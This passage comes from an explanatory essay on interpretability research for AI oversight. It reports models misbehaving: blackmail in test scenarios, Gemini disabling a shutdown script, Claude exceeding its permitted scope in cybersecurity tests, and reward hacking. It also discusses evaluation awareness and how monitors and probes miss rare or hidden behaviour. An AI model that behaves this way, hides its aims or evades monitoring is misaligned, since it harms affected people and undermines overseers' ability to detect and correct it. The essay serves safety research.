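The test scenarios are contrived, so the 8 percent isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. The direction may also have contained something besides awareness of a test. If subtracting it also pushed the model towards bad behaviour, the intervention caused some of the misalignment the team measured. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. One way would be to subtract the direction in ordinary conversations where the model doesn't suspect a test. If its behaviour also became worse there, the subtraction would be doing more than removing awareness of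 a test.

The choice of direction also affects the result. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, while others did lead to blackmail. A team that tried many directions and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour would risk exaggerating the problem. Nanda and colleagues therefore say that researchers should choose a direction by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, without tuning it to change the rate of misalignment.

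Awareness of being tested seems to influence later models more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

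The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the transcripts where awareness has no influence and in none of the 43 percent where it does. The audit would find misbehaviour in 0.57 percent of all transcripts. But if the model would have misbehaved in 10 percent of the influenced transcripts had it not suspected a test, the overall rate would have been nearly 5 percent.

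### Looking for rare events

Monitoring a model in everyday use is difficult for another reason, which is that almost everything it does is harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million actions are bad, and that a monitor detects 95 percent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Then

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, people will spend about 1,700 hours finding 95 bad actions. Perfect detection would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

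A second check can make this manageable. Suppose a more capable model reads each flagged action, catches 90 percent of the bad ones and clears 99 percent of the harmless ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which people could review in about 31 hours. Probes suit the first stage because they need little compute, and the more capable model has to read only about 1 percent of actions. Together, the two stages miss 14 or 15 of the 100 bad actions, compared with five for the monitor alone. The second stage will also clear fewer false alarms if whatever misled the probe also misleads the second model.

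*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first stage searched text instead of activations for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

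An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had led Anthropic to only three of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. Even a perfect second stage can't find a case that the first stage doesn't pass on.

### What the laboratories do now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on problems whose solutions could help make advanced AI safe, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by progress towards complete explanations, including their own. SAEs still had substantial errors, and most tools struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly,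 such as cheating and recognising when they were being tested.

The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected later. For example, researchers might practise finding an aim planted in a current model to prepare for finding hidden aims in future systems. The team learned more about SAEs from such tasks than from reconstruction error. It had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but largely they did not. It still finds SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

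The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. But the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority, and when the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. The researchers never had to examine its activations. The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

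*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the new strategy, objects that the strategy doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues do tell researchers to look for flaws in their proxies. Their example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, which could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. But the reviewer wants to know when and how researchers should check for such flaws, and who should be responsible.

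In a broader disagreement in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader feared that safety researchers were settling for small improvements and would forget that a deep understanding of intelligence was possible. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that enough of them could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic's team had also aimed for a full explanation of how models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that it would focus more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The change was partly out of concern that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary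 line of defence. With 2027 only weeks away, this still falls short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers don't yet understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, an internal monitor becomes more valuable even if its accuracy stays the same, because developers have less other evidence to rely on.

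Production monitors also need maintenance. A commenter asked Nanda whether interpretability tools would become outdated if models kept learning after release. Nanda expected this only if developers used a sizeable share of the original computing power on the extra training, or trained the model to evade the tools. Taufeeque and colleagues' results suggest he may have been too optimistic, since their deception probes stopped working after the models learned one new way to cheat.

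### Uses that tolerate errors

An imperfect tool can still help an investigator who already knows that something went wrong. In nine of 43 runs of a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that exceeded its permitted scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what this behaviour reveals about the model. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Suppose a tool suggests that a model thought its environment was simulated. Researchers can rerun the task with clear evidence that the environment is real and see whether the behaviour changes, wasting only one experiment if the tool was wrong.

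Investigators can't assume that a tool will help, though, since none of the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study improved predictions of a model's behaviour. Even a correct reading may not settle the argument Amodei hoped to settle. One researcher doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince others that the model was deceptive if its behaviour showed no sign of deception.

Errors are also tolerable in triage, where people use a tool to choose what to look at first. A false alarm wastes some time. If the tool misses a case, the developer is no worse off than without it, unless someone has dropped another check because the tool seemed good enough.

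An interpretability tool can add to existing safeguards without catching everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating at the task, and probes that detect it in real time. Such a probe is useful if it catches some cheating that a reader of the transcript would miss.

### Certifying that a model has no hidden aims

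Certification demands much more of a tool, because it treats a clean reading as evidence that nothing is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often the tool would miss a hidden aim:

chance of a hidden aim after a clean reading = (prior chance × miss rate) / (prior chance × miss rate + chance of no hidden aim × share of sound models that pass)

Suppose a model has a 10 percent prior chance of having a hidden aim, and an interpretability tool clears 99 percent of models without one. If the tool misses 5 percent of hidden aims, a clean reading lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If it misses half of them, the chance is still about 5 percent. If the model can hide its aims from the tool completely, the chance remains about 10 percent, no lower than before the test.

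Developers can measure how often a detector misses aims they have planted, but certification depends on how often it misses aims that arise unnoticed in training. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 percent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. A harmful aim also may not look malicious. One commenter pointed out that a model might decide to restrict people's freedom for their own good, which a detector trained to recognise hostility could miss.

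Formal guarantees can't yet make up for the limits of interpretability in large models, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to cause problems, an analysis of these models' training, and an alignment assessment. Each alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

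Combining them strengthens the case only to the extent that their errors are independent. If earlier models also recognised tests and behaved well because of it, Anthropic's experience with them and its assessment of the new models could both be misleading for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers expect different terms in future.
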